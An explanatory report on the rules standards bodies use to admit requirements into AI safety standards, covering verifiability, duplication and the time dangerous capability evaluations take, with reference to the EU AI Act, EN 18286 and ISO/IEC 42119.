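# Criteria for admitting requirements into AI safety standards: testability, duplication and evaluation time

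## What is a requirement in a standard, and what follows once it is admitted?

A technical standard is a document that sets out agreed rules or characteristics for repeated use, such as the dimensions of a screw thread or the steps of a laboratory test. Experts from industry, universities and civil society now write standards for artificial intelligence too. Standards bodies have rules on what can be a requirement. An assessor must be able to verify it, it should not repeat a requirement that exists elsewhere, and for some properties there must be a test that can verify it in a reasonably short time. The examples in the main international rulebook include tables, connectors and pressure vessels. An AI model is a harder case because finding out what it can do may take weeks or months, and the answer depends on the testers' methods.

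### "Shall", "should" and the test behind them

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) draft standards under shared Directives. Part 2 of the Directives (ISO/IEC, 2021) defines a requirement as an expression that conveys "objectively verifiable criteria to be fulfilled", which anyone claiming conformance must meet without deviation. Under this definition, a sentence that nobody can check is not a requirement at all. The duty is also conditional, since a manufacturer who never claims to meet the standard has no obligation under it.

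Drafters mark a requirement with "shall". "Should" marks a recommendation, a course of action that the drafters consider particularly suitable without ruling out others, and "may" grants permission. ISO and IEC forbid "must" as a substitute for "shall" because they keep it for constraints that come from outside the document, such as a law of nature. In their examples, connectors *shall* conform to the electrical characteristics in a named IEC standard, while the wiring *should* take account of the diameter of the cable. A maker can therefore ignore the advice on diameter and still claim conformity, but not if its connectors fail to meet the electrical characteristics.

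Finding out whether the connectors miss them requires a test method, a written procedure that produces the result an assessor uses to judge conformity. ISO and IEC give test methods a separate clause, with rules on apparatus, alternative methods, choosing a method by its accuracy, and the test report. Conformity assessment means applying the method and comparing the result with the requirement. The maker or an outside body may do it.

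*Standard Setting* (Pouget, Holtman and Emborg, 2022) describes a food safety standard under which the risk of lead poisoning from a food is acceptable if its lead content stays below a fixed number of parts per million. The limit is the requirement, the laboratory analysis of a representative sample is the test method, and anyone with a competent laboratory can carry out the assessment. Once experts have chosen the limit, people who know little toxicology can use it. Pouget and colleagues doubt that the experts who write AI standards will be able to offer similar numbers. They argue that the field is too diverse and lacks decades of experience with stable product types, so AI standards will probably describe processes that need expert judgement to run correctly.

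### What each type of document may contain

ISO and IEC publish several kinds of document, and only some of them can hold requirements.

| Document | When ISO or IEC publish it | May it contain requirements? |
|---|---|---|
| International Standard | Consensus exists and the organisation has approved the text | Yes |
| Technical Specification | Agreement on an International Standard may come later, but support or consensus is lacking for now, or the subject is still under technical development | Yes |
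| Publicly Available Specification | The market has an urgent need, and an outside organisation or the experts of a working group have reached consensus | Yes |
| Technical Report | The committee wants to pass on data, such as survey results or an account of the state of the art | No, and no recommendations or permissions either |

Of the document types in the table, the Technical Specification is the most relevant to a subject as unsettled as AI safety. ISO and IEC permit competing Technical Specifications on the same subject, so two rival methods of evaluating a model could both be published while researchers work out which is better, provided neither conflicts with an existing International Standard. The lighter procedure relaxes only the level of agreement required. The same definition of a requirement and the same drafting rules apply, so neither a Technical Specification nor an International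 Standard should contain a "shall" that nobody can verify.

The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), which has its own series of documents with similar names, recently moved a text up this ladder. It first issued its security provisions for AI as a Technical Specification. In January 2026, after a vote by national standards organisations, it published a European Standard that builds on them, EN 304 223. IDM's *Global Framework to Secure AI Systems* (2026) reports that the standard has 13 principles and requirements, which run from secure design to the end of a system's life, and that ETSI plans a Technical Report on how to apply them to generative AI.

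### From a voluntary document to a legal presumption

ISO and IEC documents are voluntary unless a contract or a law makes them mandatory. European Union law can also encourage companies to use a standard while leaving it voluntary. Legislators set the outcome they want, technical experts write a standard that describes how to reach it, and a company that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the law.

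The EU's AI Act uses this mechanism in Article 40. The Act regulates AI systems by risk and general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, by capability. The European Commission first sends a standardisation request to the European standards organisations. Experts in a technical committee draft the text, and national standards bodies comment on it during the enquiry stage and then hold a formal vote. After publication, the Commission assesses whether the standard matches the law and, if it does, cites it in the Official Journal of the European Union.

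Citation is the step with legal consequences. A product that complies with a cited harmonised standard enjoys a "presumption of conformity" with the legal requirements that the standard covers. The European Commission explains in its published answers on AI standards that this shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, which have to disprove conformity. The Commission put it more strongly in a reply included in a case document of the European Ombudsman, the EU's watchdog for maladministration, where it called manufacturers who rely on cited standards "automatically deemed compliant". The burden-of-proof explanation is more careful, because authorities can still show that a product does not conform. A company may also ignore the standard and interpret the law for itself, but it then has to make its own case for conformity.

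Whether a proposed provision is admitted as a "shall" therefore matters a great deal. The Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) points out in *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* that documents containing only guidance and recommendations cannot support a presumption of conformity. If a committee finds a proposed requirement on model testing too vague to verify and turns it into a "should", a developer can skip the testing and keep the presumption. A committee can also err by admitting a requirement because it is easy to check. If the check is shallow, a developer who passes gains legal protection for having shown very little. The JRC also argues that an excessive number of requirements would be counterproductive, especially if they are abstract or open-ended.

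In the United States, state legislation creates the need for checkable criteria. Illinois SB 315 and California SB 813 call for outside audits. A duty to test a model "adequately" is hard to audit, because two competent auditors could read the same file and disagree. If the criterion is that the developer ran a named evaluation, recorded the settings and kept the results, both auditors will look for the same records, though those records may not prove that the model is safe.

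### Where AI standards stand in December 2026

Two of the European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, set up a joint AI committee, JTC 21, in June 2021. In May 2023 the Commission asked them for standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, robustness and cybersecurity. All ten concern "high-risk" AI systems, the Act's term for uses such as hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The work has run late from the start. *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament Research note updated on 21 October 2026, records that the committee missed its first deadline of April 2025 and an extended deadline of August 2025. The JRC attributed the early delays to difficulty agreeing on new work items and their scope. CEN and CENELEC also do not pay the experts who draft the standards.

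In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC took what they called exceptional measures. According to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, they asked JTC 21 to form a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, and they agreed to skip the formal vote on a standard if its enquiry went well. Comments from the enquiry would then be left for the next version. The two organisations aimed to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

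One of the requested standards, EN 18286, has completed the process. It covers the quality management system of an organisation that provides AI systems, meaning its governance, its documentation and its control of a system from development to retirement. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation, dates its adoption to 12 July 2026, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication at the end of that month. The Commission has since cited it in the Official Journal, through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, and it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October. The law firm Arthur Cox, in *Horizon Scanner* (2026), confirms that providers who implement it will have a presumption of conformity with Article 17 of the Act, on quality management. The presumption covers only that article. When the Parliament's researchers updated their note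 a week after the citation, the rest of the requested standards were still in development.

EN 18286 consists largely of process requirements, which govern what a developer does and records. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) describes it as turning legal requirements into "practical processes which can be verified". An assessor can ask to see a procedure and its records without waiting for a long test of the AI system. The Commission had asked for a new document because the existing international standard on AI management, ISO/IEC 42001, had different aims from the Act.

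The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. As Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains, the regulation moved the high-risk obligations to 2 December 2027 for one group of systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts, and its recitals give the late standards as one reason. The new dates are fixed, so the obligations will apply even if the missing standards are late again.

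The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), of 27 November, asks the Commission for more openness about how committees reach their decisions. Pouget and colleagues explain that confidentiality rules stop the experts from revealing working drafts or discussions, and that a working group may settle a dispute by leaving out the controversial material. If the finished standard contains no requirement on some risk, an outsider may be unable to tell whether a proposed requirement failed a rule on verifiability or was dropped because the experts disagreed.

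None of this work covers general-purpose AI models themselves. The Commission's request left out the Act's obligations for them, although the JRC expects the high-risk standards to apply to systems that include such a model. As of October 2026 the Commission had issued no separate request for standards on these models. MLex's *EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* reports that the Commission chose to try out the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice first.

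Independent experts drafted that Code in consultation with a wide range of interested parties, and the EU published it on 10 July 2025. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter, which includes provisions on evaluation, applies to the most capable models, those the Act classes as having systemic risk. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral are among the signatories. The Commission has endorsed the Code and regards it as a practical tool much like a harmonised standard, but its legal standing is weaker. Developers can use the Code to show that they meet their obligations, although only a cited harmonised standard can give them a presumption of conformity.

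The obligations themselves are already in force. Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, in which testers look for weaknesses and ways to misuse the model. The Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), an Arabic-language news report from October, describes the Commission's review of replies from more than 30 companies about their safety and security measures. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, also mentioned guidance to companies on how to evaluate their models and how much time this takes.

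### A subject whose tests are slow

The problem of time is most acute in dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new model could break into a company's network. The evaluators build a practice network with known weaknesses, connect the model to ordinary hacking tools, and count how many of the steps towards the central server it completes. If it reaches the server, they have their answer. If it stops halfway, the model may lack the ability, or the evaluators may have given it poor tools, unclear instructions or too little computing time. So they improve the set-up and try again. Specialists call this work of drawing out a model's best performance elicitation, and it has no natural end point.

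A laboratory that measures lead in food follows a written method, and a second competent laboratory should get nearly the same figure. But when evaluators test a model for a dangerous capability and find nothing, the result reflects their effort as well as the model's limits, and more effort takes more time. ISO and IEC tell drafters not to specify a product's stability, reliability or lifetime unless a known test can verify the claim in a reasonably short time. Applied to dangerous capabilities, a similar rule would favour short evaluations over long ones, although a short evaluation that finds nothing may only show that the evaluators stopped early.

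## Which rules decide whether a proposed requirement is admitted?

Before a requirement can appear in an ISO or IEC standard, national standards bodies must vote to start a project, for instance on evaluating AI models for hacking ability, and the experts who draft the text must find a wording that satisfies the drafting rules. Part 1 of the ISO/IEC Directives covers the vote and Part 2 covers the drafting. A large majority in the vote doesn't make the drafting much easier. A committee could approve a project and discover two years later that it cannot use "shall", the word that marks a requirement, in most of the sentences it wants to write.

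### How a project gets approved

National bodies, other committees and some outside organisations can propose new work. In the 21st edition of Part 1, ISO/IEC (2026) require the proposer to justify the project on a form, name a project leader and supply a first draft or at least an outline. The committee's leadership compares the proposal with existing work and may add comments. The participating members, the national bodies that have agreed to take an active part, then vote by correspondence. The project goes ahead if two-thirds of those voting support it and at least four of the supporters promise experts, or at least five in a committee of more than 16 members. A vote against counts only if the member explains it.

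These voting conditions show whether people want the standard and will work on it, but not whether anyone can measure what it will require.

The current edition came into force on 5 October 2026. It replaced the previous Part 1 and the separate supplements of ISO, IEC and JTC 1, their joint committee for information technology. In a circular to its members, ISO (2026) listed twenty main changes, several of which affect how projects are approved. A committee's chair can now cut the ballot from 12 weeks to 8 without a formal committee resolution. Proposers must show that the work fits the committee's strategic business plan, or explain why it doesn't, and describe how they will consider the relevance of gender to the work.

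The new time limits probably matter more for AI safety. A project has 36 months to reach the approval stage, where the final vote takes place, or the central office cancels it automatically. An International Standard can get one extension of up to 12 months. Subjects too immature for a schedule can begin as preliminary work items, but these now lapse if nobody turns them into a formal proposal within 24 months. Together, the limits give a committee about six years from first exploration to the approval stage, plus the time for the ballot on the proposal.

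Time spent on interlaboratory testing, in which laboratories compare their results on a proposed test, doesn't count towards the 36 months. The committee's secretary asks for the project to go "on hold", and the committee reviews the testing at each plenary meeting. This exemption could help with model evaluations, because the committee could wait if five laboratories needed a year to find out whether they get the same answer about the same model.

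Part 1 also provides for the enforcement of Part 2. If a draft doesn't conform to Part 2, the central office sends it back for correction before registering it for the enquiry, the main vote by national bodies, and does so again before the final draft. Each project may now also have an editor, whose job includes checking conformity. It is uncertain how well these checks work for verifiability. An editor can spot the word "adequate" in a requirement but may not know whether there is a sound test of a model's ability to find software flaws. In practice, that judgement probably falls to the experts who wrote the requirement and the national bodies that comment on it.

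A new adoption process, which replaced the fast-track procedure, lets a committee take a document that another organisation has published and put it to the enquiry vote as a candidate International Standard. If a committee member or liaison organisation proposes the document, ISO/IEC require it to follow only the Part 2 policies on patents, trade names, copyright and neutrality on who assesses conformity. The other Part 2 rules, including verifiability, are recommendations on this route. An industry consortium's evaluation protocol could therefore become an International Standard containing a "shall" requirement that Part 2 would have barred the committee from writing itself.

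Voting is the main safeguard. Two-thirds of the participating members who vote must support starting the adoption. At the enquiry, the document needs two-thirds of the participating members' votes, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be negative. A national body that considers a requirement untestable can vote against the document on technical grounds. If the comments call for immediate changes, either the adoption ends or the document goes through normal development, where Part 2 applies in full.

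### What Part 2 demands of a single requirement

The 2021 edition of Part 2 still applies, since the new Part 1 refers to clauses of "Part 2:2021". According to the circular, the drafting rules for management system standards, such as ISO/IEC 42001, are now in Part 2, but ISO describes this as a reorganisation that does not change current practice.

Under the performance principle in Clause 5.4, drafters should, wherever possible, specify what a product does and leave its design open. In the Directives' example, a standard for tables could require four wooden legs, or it could require that the table meet set criteria for stability and strength. The second version lets a manufacturer use three legs, steel, or something not yet invented. ISO and IEC prefer it because a standard that fixes the design can hold back better designs.

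The same choice arises in AI standards. "The developer shall exclude attack code from the training data" prescribes a way of building the model. "The model shall not reach the central server of the specified practice network" is a performance requirement, which the developer can meet by filtering the data, by further training or by some method that doesn't exist yet. A developer who filters the data carefully still fails the performance requirement if the model reaches the server.

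ISO and IEC warn in their Directives that performance requirements can lead to complicated tests that take a long time and cost a lot, so drafters need to consider whether a description of the product would serve better. Under this guidance, a slow evaluation gives an AI committee reason to consider a different kind of requirement, but doesn't require it to drop the subject. The Directives also accept that tests on the finished product are sometimes not enough. Their example is the pressure vessel, where an assessor may have to inspect the manufacturing process. A weld with a hidden flaw may pass a test on the finished vessel and fail later. An AI committee could make a similar case for process requirements on how a developer trains and evaluates a model.

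Clause 5.5 contains the general rule on verifiability, which excludes phrases such as "sufficiently strong". Many first attempts at an AI safety requirement would fail this rule. For example, an assessor could not use "The model shall be robust against misuse" to tell a robust model from a weak one. The drafters would have to specify the kinds of misuse, the test and the required result.

The same clause requires claims about stability, reliability or lifetime to have a test that gives a result in a "reasonably short time", and adds that a manufacturer's guarantee is no substitute. Suppose a standard required a lamp to work for 20 years. By the time a buyer could check, the lamp would be obsolete, and until then every manufacturer could claim conformity with little risk of being proved wrong. A guarantee would give the buyer some money back if the lamp failed, but it wouldn't show that the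 lamp lasts.

ISO and IEC put no figure on "reasonably short". The rule depends on whether a quick test exists, so an inadmissible requirement can become admissible once somebody develops one. Hardware engineers have had considerable success in developing faster tests. IEC's *Methods for product accelerated testing* (2023) gives guidance on tests that find design weaknesses or provide information about reliability in a shortened period. With a suitable accelerated test, a committee can include a lifetime requirement without anyone having to observe the product for its whole life.

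Clause 5.9 covers standards that, instead of setting a limit, require the supplier to declare a value, for example on a label. This is reasonable for a property such as the noise of a washing machine, because buyers differ in how much noise they will accept for a lower price. ISO and IEC don't accept a declaration as a replacement for health and safety requirements. If a standard only required a declaration, a dangerous product would conform as long as its supplier was honest about the danger. The people at risk may also never see the label, or may have had no part in the purchase.

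If dangerous capabilities count as a matter of health and safety, as they seem to, the clause weakens the case for requiring developers only to publish their models' scores on a cyberattack evaluation. A committee might choose this compromise if it cannot agree on a limit, but a developer whose model had an alarming score would then conform by publishing it. Publication may still be useful as one requirement among several, since it gives outsiders something to check, but it cannot replace a requirement on what the model may do or what the developer must do about a bad result.

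### Does the short-time rule cover "the model cannot do X"?

Suppose a committee wants to require that a model be unable to take over a company's network, but the only evaluation experts trust takes three months. Clause 5.5 might block the requirement, depending on how one reads "stability, reliability or lifetime".

On a narrow reading, clause 5.5 doesn't cover capabilities. The three properties it names all describe how a product holds up over a period of use, while a capability is something the model has or lacks on the day of the test, more like the breaking strength of a rope. ISO and IEC could have ruled out every requirement that depends on a slow test, but they named three properties instead. The warning in clause 5.4 also supports this reading, since it would be odd to ask drafters to weigh the length and cost of performance tests if clause 5.5 already prohibited every long one.

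The argument for reading the rule broadly is that it exists to keep out claims nobody can check while the answer still matters. A claim that a model "cannot" do something covers every prompt, tool and method of further training that people might try for as long as the model is in use. Some of those tools don't exist on the day of the test, and a model that fails with this year's software may succeed with next year's. Engineers usually define reliability as the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. If helping with an attack counts as a failure, then "the model will not help with an attack" is a reliability claim.

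The narrow reading fits the words better, but it saves fewer requirements from exclusion than one might hope. A requirement with an unlimited "cannot" already fails the general rule on verifiability, because no number of failed attempts proves that the next one will fail. A claim about safeguards, such as that the model will keep refusing requests for attack code throughout its deployment, counts as a claim about reliability on either reading.

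The readings therefore differ only on claims that are limited enough to verify but slow to test. One such claim is that the model doesn't reach the central server of a specified practice network within a set number of attempts, using a set list of tools. If the attempts take three months and no faster method exists, the narrow reading admits the requirement, while the broad reading excludes it unless the committee decides that three months is reasonably short. Three months might be short enough for a product that stays on the market for ten years, but a verdict that takes that long loses much of its value if the developer will replace the model within the year.

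### W3C's list for web accessibility

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops standards for the web, has more specific rules about testing. Its Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) aim to make web pages usable for people with disabilities. They consist largely of "success criteria" that a page either meets or fails, such as a minimum contrast between text and background. For version 2.2, the working group listed its conditions for new criteria in *WCAG 2.2 Success criterion acceptance requirements*. The list has much less authority than the ISO/IEC Directives because it is guidance on a wiki page, with a notice that the page may contain errors and doesn't necessarily represent consensus, and the group kept the right to change it.

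Under the list, a success criterion must be testable, either automatically or by one person working by hand, and the tools must be available before the draft reaches a late stage of W3C's process called Candidate Recommendation. Different testers must also get consistent results, and the group gives agreement among eight out of ten testers as an example. This condition is separate from testability because testers can follow a clear procedure and still disagree about what they saw. W3C asks for fairly little proof of consistency. Proposers can show it through "inherent logic" or examples without recruiting ten testers and counting how many agree, so meeting the condition doesn't establish that real testers would agree that often.

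Some of the other rules resemble those of ISO and IEC. A criterion must describe the condition a page has to meet and leave the method open, as under the performance principle, and it must not repeat what an existing criterion requires. Even a criterion that is easy to test must also address a situation that puts users with a disability at a disproportionate disadvantage.

The rule on testing effort is only a "should". Testing should not require very large manual efforts, and the group gives this less weight if a tool that speeds up the testing is very likely to arrive soon after publication. Effort matters because a large website has thousands of pages, and checking them costs money. But a strict limit would exclude criteria that need human judgement, such as whether the description of an image makes sense.

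Before a criterion enters the working group's draft, it must also have two independent implementations (web pages that meet it) and approved techniques for meeting it with readily available technology. This protects developers from a requirement that is testable but impossible to satisfy. The proposal template requires the proposer to describe how to test the criterion and supply an example of content that passes.

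W3C can also give a hard-to-test criterion a lower priority. WCAG has three levels of conformance, A, AA and AAA, and a website that claims only level AA doesn't have to meet the AAA criteria. In a draft of its requirements for version 2.2, W3C (2019) explains that a criterion may be at level AAA because of "very limited testability", and that the group needs evidence of better testability before moving it to AA. An ISO committee can get a roughly similar effect by writing "should", which makes the provision a recommendation. Nobody can claim conformity with a recommendation, though, whereas a website can still claim to meet an AAA criterion.

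A dangerous capability evaluation would not easily meet some of the criteria on this list. W3C assumes a single evaluator, but building a practice network and attacking it with a model may take a team, and the results would have to be consistent across teams. The time required would be a smaller obstacle, because the working group treats effort as one consideration among others.

### Keeping the requirement apart from the assessment

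A proposed requirement can also be in the wrong kind of document. "An independent laboratory shall evaluate the model before release" combines a demand on the model with a decision about who checks it, and ISO and IEC want drafters to keep these apart. Their guidance, *Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC 17007, second edition, February 2026), distinguishes requirements for the thing under assessment, methods for a particular activity such as a test, and rules for the assessment as a whole. It is for regulators, insurers and industry associations as well as standards committees, and it also covers codes of practice and regulations.

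The draft of ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2025) put to a vote in October 2024 says that a document containing requirements should not also specify whether the supplier, the buyer or an independent body does the checking, what certificate follows, or how surveillance continues afterwards, because different users need different arrangements. A factory operator might declare for itself that its waste stays below the limits for hazardous materials, while a regulator might insist on independent certification before a product enters the market. A standard that fixed one arrangement would be less useful to those who need another. The final wording may differ from the draft, but the published edition keeps the principles of separation and of neutrality about who does the assessment.

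The draft allows a document to include sampling and test methods where these are necessary for repeatable and reproducible results, provided that they have their own section. This matters for AI because if a requirement named a capability but left the test set-up to each evaluator, their results would not be comparable. An AI safety standard could therefore state the requirement in one clause and the set-up in another, and leave the question of requiring an independent evaluator to a law or certification scheme.

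A standard that is neutral about who assesses conformity lets a developer assess its own model and still claim conformity, which people who want outside evaluation may see as a loss. The counterargument is that legislators and customers should decide whether to require outside evaluation, and they can add that condition when they cite the standard. Neutrality does make the wording of a requirement more important, because if the developer may be the assessor, a vague requirement lets the party with the most at stake decide what it means.

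### How the rules compare

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardises the protocols that computers use to communicate, relies more heavily on implementations. *Reducing the Standards Track to Two Maturity Levels* (Housley, Crocker and Burger, 2011) requires at least two independent implementations that work together, widespread deployment and successful experience in operation for the IETF's highest grade, the Internet Standard. If two teams can build compatible software from the same text, the text is probably clear and complete. One could check a test method for AI in the same way, by giving the written procedure to two evaluation teams and seeing whether they reach the same verdict on the same model.

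The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) is mainly concerned with procedure. It accredits the organisations that write American National Standards and, under its *Essential Requirements*, expects them to be open to affected parties, balance the interests involved, seek consensus and try to resolve conflicts with existing standards. ANSI largely leaves it to these organisations to decide whether a particular requirement is testable.

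*A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates topics that are ready for standardisation, such as terminology, from topics that need more scientific work first. A standard written too early can lock in a poor method, and companies that have paid to comply with it will be reluctant to change. NIST's categories apply to whole topics, so a particular requirement may not be ready even if its topic is.

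| Body and rule | Condition | Force | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC, Directives, Part 1 | Two-thirds of voting members support the project, and four or five of them supply experts | Binding | Somebody must want the standard and do the work |
| ISO/IEC, Directives, Part 2 | Assessors can verify the requirement objectively; claims about stability, reliability or lifetime need a reasonably quick test; performance comes before design where possible | Binding in normal development, mostly a recommendation for documents adopted on a committee's or liaison organisation's proposal | Buyers and assessors can check a claim, and designers stay free to innovate |
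| ISO/IEC, 17007 | Requirements, test methods and assessment rules stay separate | Guidance | Users can choose who assesses and how |
| W3C, list for WCAG 2.2 | A criterion is testable, gives consistent results, repeats no existing criterion and has two implementations; very large manual effort should be unnecessary | Working-group guidance | Testers reach the same verdict, and websites can meet the criterion |
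| IETF, Internet Standard | Two independent implementations work together and are in wide use | Binding for the highest grade | Independent teams can work from the text |
| ANSI, *Essential Requirements* | The process is open, balanced and based on consensus | Binding for accredited developers | No single interest controls the standard |
| NIST, readiness of AI topics | The scientific basis is mature enough | Advice on priorities | Premature standards can lock in poor methods |

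The short-time rule in Part 2 is the only one in the table that can exclude a requirement solely because its test takes too long, and it covers only three properties. An ISO committee considering a requirement that takes three months to evaluate would have to argue about what "reliability" means. W3C's working group would spend more time on whether different testers get the same result. That may be the harder condition for AI evaluations to meet, because two teams can still disagree about which tools the model should have had, even if faster computers shorten the evaluation.

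## What does the rule against duplication do to AI safety standards?

The rule against duplication keeps a requirement out of a standard if another standard already contains it, even when the requirement is verifiable. This is likely to affect safety standards for AI models often, since there are already standards on AI management, software testing and cybersecurity. The hard part is deciding whether an existing requirement is the same as the proposed one or only deals with the same topic.

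### Clause 5.7 and the WTO code

Clause 5.7 of the ISO/IEC Directives, Part 2, covers "avoidance of duplication and unnecessary deviations". Before drafting, experts have to check whether an applicable standard exists. If they need a requirement from another document, they should refer to it instead of copying it. A test method that suits two or more types of product should have its own document, so that each product standard can refer to it and note any changes. W3C also excludes success criteria that repeat existing ones.

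The main problem with duplicating a requirement is that the copies become different over time. Suppose a standard for chatbots and a standard for coding agents both contain the same procedure for attacking a practice network, and one committee later doubles the number of attempts. The same model could then pass one standard and fail the other without anyone having decided that it should. If both committees refer to a single method document, they can still set different limits, but they will measure in the same way.

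A reference to another document can be dated, which fixes one edition, or undated, which adopts each new edition automatically. In AI evaluations, a dated reference keeps results from different years comparable, but the method may rely on tools that attackers have stopped using. An undated reference keeps the tools current, but it lets another committee change what developers have to do. A dated reference with a planned review is probably safer for anything that decides whether a model passes.

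The World Trade Organization (WTO) has a related rule in its Code of Good Practice for standards bodies. National bodies that accept the code must make every effort to avoid duplicating the work of other bodies in their country, or of international and regional bodies. Regional bodies such as CEN have the same duty towards international bodies. The rule is meant to help trade, because a manufacturer that faces five national standards for a plug may have to make a different version for each.

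Under the code, standards bodies should also base their standards on existing international ones, unless those would be ineffective or inappropriate, for instance because they give insufficient protection. A regional body with a good reason can therefore write its own standard on a topic that ISO and IEC have already covered.

ISO and IEC have their own exception to the rule against duplication, which allows competing Technical Specifications that offer different technical solutions to a problem. This exception doesn't justify publishing the same method twice.

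### Two management standards for AI

ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286 are a good test of the rule because both cover how organisations should manage AI. ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. According to SGS's *EN 18286* (2026), any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI can apply it, whatever its sector or country. EN 18286 is mainly for providers of high-risk AI systems that must comply with the EU's AI Act. SGS has a commercial interest in both standards because it is a testing and certification company.

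Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* reports that by May 2024 the Commission's AI Office had indicated that ISO/IEC 42001 was not fully aligned with the Act. The JRC gave two reasons for a similar view. The first was that international work on AI tended to protect the organisation's objectives, whereas the Act protects individuals' health, safety and fundamental rights. A bank, for example, could manage its own legal and financial risks from a lending system very well and pay little attention to the people whose applications the system wrongly rejects. The second was that the international work concentrated on organisations, while the Act regulates products.

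Smith raises another problem, which concerns the controls in ISO/IEC 42001, the specific measures listed in its annex. An organisation selects controls from the list and can leave some out if it explains why. A standard meant to support the Act can't allow this, because the legal duties behind the controls aren't optional. Under the October 2025 draft of EN 18286, reproduced in part in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a provider may choose to demonstrate compliance through harmonised standards, other standards or its own technical solutions, but it has to cover every legal requirement that applies.

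Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli (2026), in *EN 18286*, compared the two standards with Article 17 of the Act, which requires a quality management system, and showed where the international standard falls short. They work for BSI, which sells certification and training for AI standards.

| Duty under Article 17 | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy for complying with the Act | No equivalent | Clause 4.4 |
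| Design, verification and validation of each AI system | General process requirements, with selectable controls | Clauses 8.3 and 8.4 |
| Data management | Selectable controls | Clause 8.5 |
| Monitoring of systems after sale | Evaluation of the organisation's performance | Clause 9.4 |
| Reports of serious incidents | No equivalent | Clause 9.5 |
| Communication with authorities | No equivalent | Clause 7.3.3 |

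The two standards also differ in what an assessor examines. Under ISO/IEC 42001, an assessor looks at whether the organisation governs its AI responsibly. Under EN 18286, the provider first lists the AI systems that its quality management covers, and the assessor needs evidence for each of them. In the draft, CEN takes its definition of "quality" from ISO 9000, the vocabulary for quality management, but limits it to fulfilling regulatory requirements and leaves out customers' expectations. A recruitment tool that satisfied employers but broke the rules protecting applicants would therefore have poor quality.

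There is still a lot of overlap. Naderi and colleagues rate the overlap as high for documentation, management responsibility, planning, support and performance evaluation. This is their own judgement, but it suggests that a company with a working ISO/IEC 42001 system already has much of what it needs. The JRC had suggested that a European standard could refer to the relevant clauses of the international one. The CEN draft instead has no normative references (those that make another document's content binding), but an informative annex shows which clauses correspond.

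That looks like the repetition that clause 5.7 is meant to prevent, and CEN and CENELEC use an adapted version of the same drafting rules. But there are arguments for a self-contained text. CEN had to change many of the definitions it borrowed. For example, the usual ISO definition of a requirement includes needs that are "generally implied", and CEN removed those words because it wanted only stated obligations. A provider can also follow a self-contained standard without buying a second one and working out which parts apply. The drawback is that two committees now maintain rules on matters such as document control, and a company that uses both standards will have to watch for differences.

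CEN did try to avoid duplicated work inside companies. Under the draft, a medical device maker that already has a quality management system can add the new requirements to it instead of running a second system.

EN 18286 and ISO/IEC 42001 cover the same topic and share some requirements, but many appear only in the European standard. One way to check whether a proposed requirement duplicates an existing one is to imagine a company that meets the existing requirement but fails the proposed one. For example, a company could have an AI policy, trained staff and regular management reviews, but no procedure for reporting a serious incident to the authorities. It could conform to ISO/IEC 42001 but would fail clause 9.5 of EN 18286, so the clause isn't a duplicate. If nobody can think of such a company, the proposed requirement probably adds nothing.

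Whether a standard can reuse an existing requirement also depends on what the requirement applies to. Naderi and colleagues examined how much of EN 18286 would still apply to a provider whose systems aren't high-risk. They found that an assessor could fully assess about 47% of the clauses, that another 37% would need reinterpretation, and that about 16% would lose their content because they depend on legal duties such a provider doesn't have. A committee writing a standard for general-purpose models would face a similar problem if it referred to the whole of EN 18286, so it would need to pick the clauses that still make sense for a model.

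### Shared test methods for AI

ISO and IEC are dividing test methods for AI across a series, ISO/IEC 42119, which builds on ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, an older series on software testing. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025) gives an overview of testing AI systems, with requirements and guidance on applying the older series to AI. Testers can use the existing software standard to learn how to write a test plan, so the new document can focus on what is different about AI.

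The subcommittees for software engineering and for AI also helped avoid duplication by preparing Part 2 jointly. If they had worked separately, each might have written its own account of how to test a machine-learning model.

The other parts are less advanced, and four have a bearing on AI safety evaluations.

| Part of ISO/IEC 42119 | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Part 2 | Overview of testing AI systems | Technical Specification, published in November 2025 |
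| Part 3 | Verification and validation analysis | Draft Technical Specification in April 2026 |
| Part 7 | Red teaming | Approved work item in May 2026 |
| Part 8 | Quality assessment of generative AI systems that turn text prompts into text | Approved work item in June 2026, with a draft from the working group |

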